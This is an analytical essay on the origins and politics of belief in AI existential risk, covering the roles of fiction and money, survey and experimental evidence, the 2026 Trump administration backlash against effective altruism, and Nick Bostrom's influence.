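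The historian Jill Lepore puts more weight on fiction than on religion. Her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, traces the fantasy of rule by machine through more than a century of stories. She told Hedges (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, that Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Altman speak fondly of the science fiction they read as boys. Kane reports in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* that she thinks they read it badly, since the stories nearly always present a world ruled by machines as a nightmare. On superintelligence, at least, Musk and Altman seem to have recognized the danger, because both warned that it might destroy humanity.

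A resemblance to religion proves little, because any warning of disaster or promise of salvation can sound religious, even a true warning about nuclear war. A more useful question is whether believers respond to evidence. Geoffrey Hinton had heard Bostrom's case by 2015, when he still didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. In 2023 he left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

In September 2026, an interviewer asked Hinton about an estimate that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Hinton called it "not unreasonable", according to Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. MacAskill knew the argument for years before AI's progress helped to change his mind.

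The religious comparison fits people better if they were already certain in the 1990s, when there was little evidence about how AI would develop. Farrell is right that Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky worked out their visions long before today's models existed. But in June 2025 he also doubted that current methods would soon lead to AI that improves itself, and that doubt looks much less justified now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

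### A story that sells

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, attributes the belief to money and power in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He argues that if AI threatens everyone, the companies building it can pose as humanity's reluctant guardians. If AI is humanity's last invention, investors may stop asking when it will make a profit. Each company can also justify going faster by pointing to a less careful rival.

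O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board fired Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the motive was profit all along.

Ball, a science writer, makes a similar case in Prospect. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. Maréchal points out that when SpaceX offered shares to the public in June 2026, it relied heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is near.

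The 2023 crisis is good evidence that financial pressure could override OpenAI's board, but weaker evidence of what anyone believed. Bostrom's book came out the year before OpenAI was founded, so the companies did not invent the story. O'Sullivan also says the story helps them avoid regulation, but one of his own examples, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, placed its strongest obligations on the developers of the largest models, who were often the people telling the story.

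Some people who repeat the warning have little to gain from making AI companies look indispensable. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball replies that the public shouldn't assume that the people who make the technology know best. That is fair, since knowing how to train a model is different from knowing whether society can survive it, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction much less likely.

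Money may explain who leads AI companies better than it explains what those leaders believe. Suppose one in ten would-be founders thinks AI will decide the future. If investors back half of these believers but only one in twenty of the others, believers will run 53 per cent of the funded companies. A minority view would then look like the view of the industry, even though nobody had lied or changed their mind.

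### Does talk of extinction distract people?

O'Sullivan also thinks that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits.

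Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about extinction. The headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. Hoes called the catastrophic predictions "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against this result, as the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out.

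This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people worry less about other problems. But O'Sullivan is mainly worried about governments and funders, which the experiments did not test. Limited time for legislation makes it harder for a minister to act on two problems than for a person to worry about both.

Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to stir up the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

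Officials seem to have been more receptive. Farrell says he learned from off-the-record conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon. He says they denied China the most advanced AI chips mainly because of this, hoping that a lead of a couple of years would give America an enduring advantage. Readers can't check his unnamed sources, but if he is right, American foreign policy was based partly on something close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

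### How a small field spreads its ideas

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. Members develop these ideas and pass them on through careers advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In an abstract for a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ahmed adds that members have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

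A newcomer could therefore meet the argument on a forum, get careers advice from someone who accepts it and then write papers for colleagues who accept it too. People there may hear too few objections. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual community, AI safety avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. But Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth. Climate scientists also have conferences, mentors and prizes, so the study can't show that AI safety spreads its ideas in an unusual way, or that the ideas are wrong.

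Many AI researchers outside this community also take the danger seriously. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was higher, at 10 per cent, when the question was only about this happening because people couldn't control AI, although that is just one of the ways it could happen.

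The inconsistency suggests that many answers were rough guesses. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to reply. Even so, membership of a small movement can't easily explain so many answers. But the survey's questions were about disaster, not the hinge of history.

### The backlash

In September 2026 the Trump administration began its own attack on the ideology behind AI safety. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) responded to recent calls by several prominent people for slower AI development by posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

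Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for demanding tougher regulation. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes effective altruists as the campaign's chosen enemy.

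Michael's explanation is oddly similar to Gebru and Torres's, though they want to stop the race to AGI and he wants America to win it. Sacks and O'Sullivan agree that talk of doom serves an agenda, but Sacks thinks it leads to more regulation and O'Sullivan thinks it leads to less.

The label also fitted Amodei badly. He has said that he shares only some of effective altruism's ideas and isn't an effective altruist. As a student, though, he seriously discussed how many chickens' lives were worth one human life, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a summary of the New York Times profile. The administration could evidently work with people whose supposed ideology it had just condemned, since by 28 September Amodei had gone from being the target of a "MAGA smear campaign" to dining privately with Trump at the White House, as Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's man of the moment*.

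Trump's officials rejected the danger from AI itself but kept part of the view, treating the race with China as vital. The administration argues that caution could make America fall behind. Falling behind matters most if the country that leads in AI gains a great deal of power.

Torres wants opposition to come from the left instead. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, Torres was setting up an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoped to influence young progressives entering Congress.

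### How much of this is Bostrom's doing?

Bostrom's critics credit him with a lot of influence. O'Sullivan writes that *Superintelligence* "transformed fringe internet philosophy into mainstream discourse", and complains that Bostrom's careful categories made wild speculation look scientific. Bostrom gave the subject much of its vocabulary and academic respectability.

Bostrom's influence on the leaders' beliefs is harder to establish. The evidence is strongest for Musk and Altman, who both recommended the book before they helped found OpenAI. But Torres's summary of the New York Times profile names Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the writers who shaped Amodei's outlook, and Legg finished his thesis before the book came out. Farrell also names Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, along with Vinge, as the main sources of today's debates about AI.

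If Bostrom had stayed in physics, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil would still have written about machines that surpass people, and Yudkowsky would still have warned that such machines might kill everyone. Deep learning would have worked just as well. Legg and Hassabis would probably have founded DeepMind, and its success would probably have attracted rivals whose leaders thought they were building the most important invention in history.

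Without Bostrom, work on the dangers of AI would have suffered more. The Future of Humanity Institute would not have existed to employ researchers, and effective altruists might have taken longer to move money and careers into AI safety. Yudkowsky could have made the case himself, but he had little academic standing. Bostrom combined Parfit's concern for the distant future with the extropians' expectations about AI, and he worked at a university whose reputation reassured donors.
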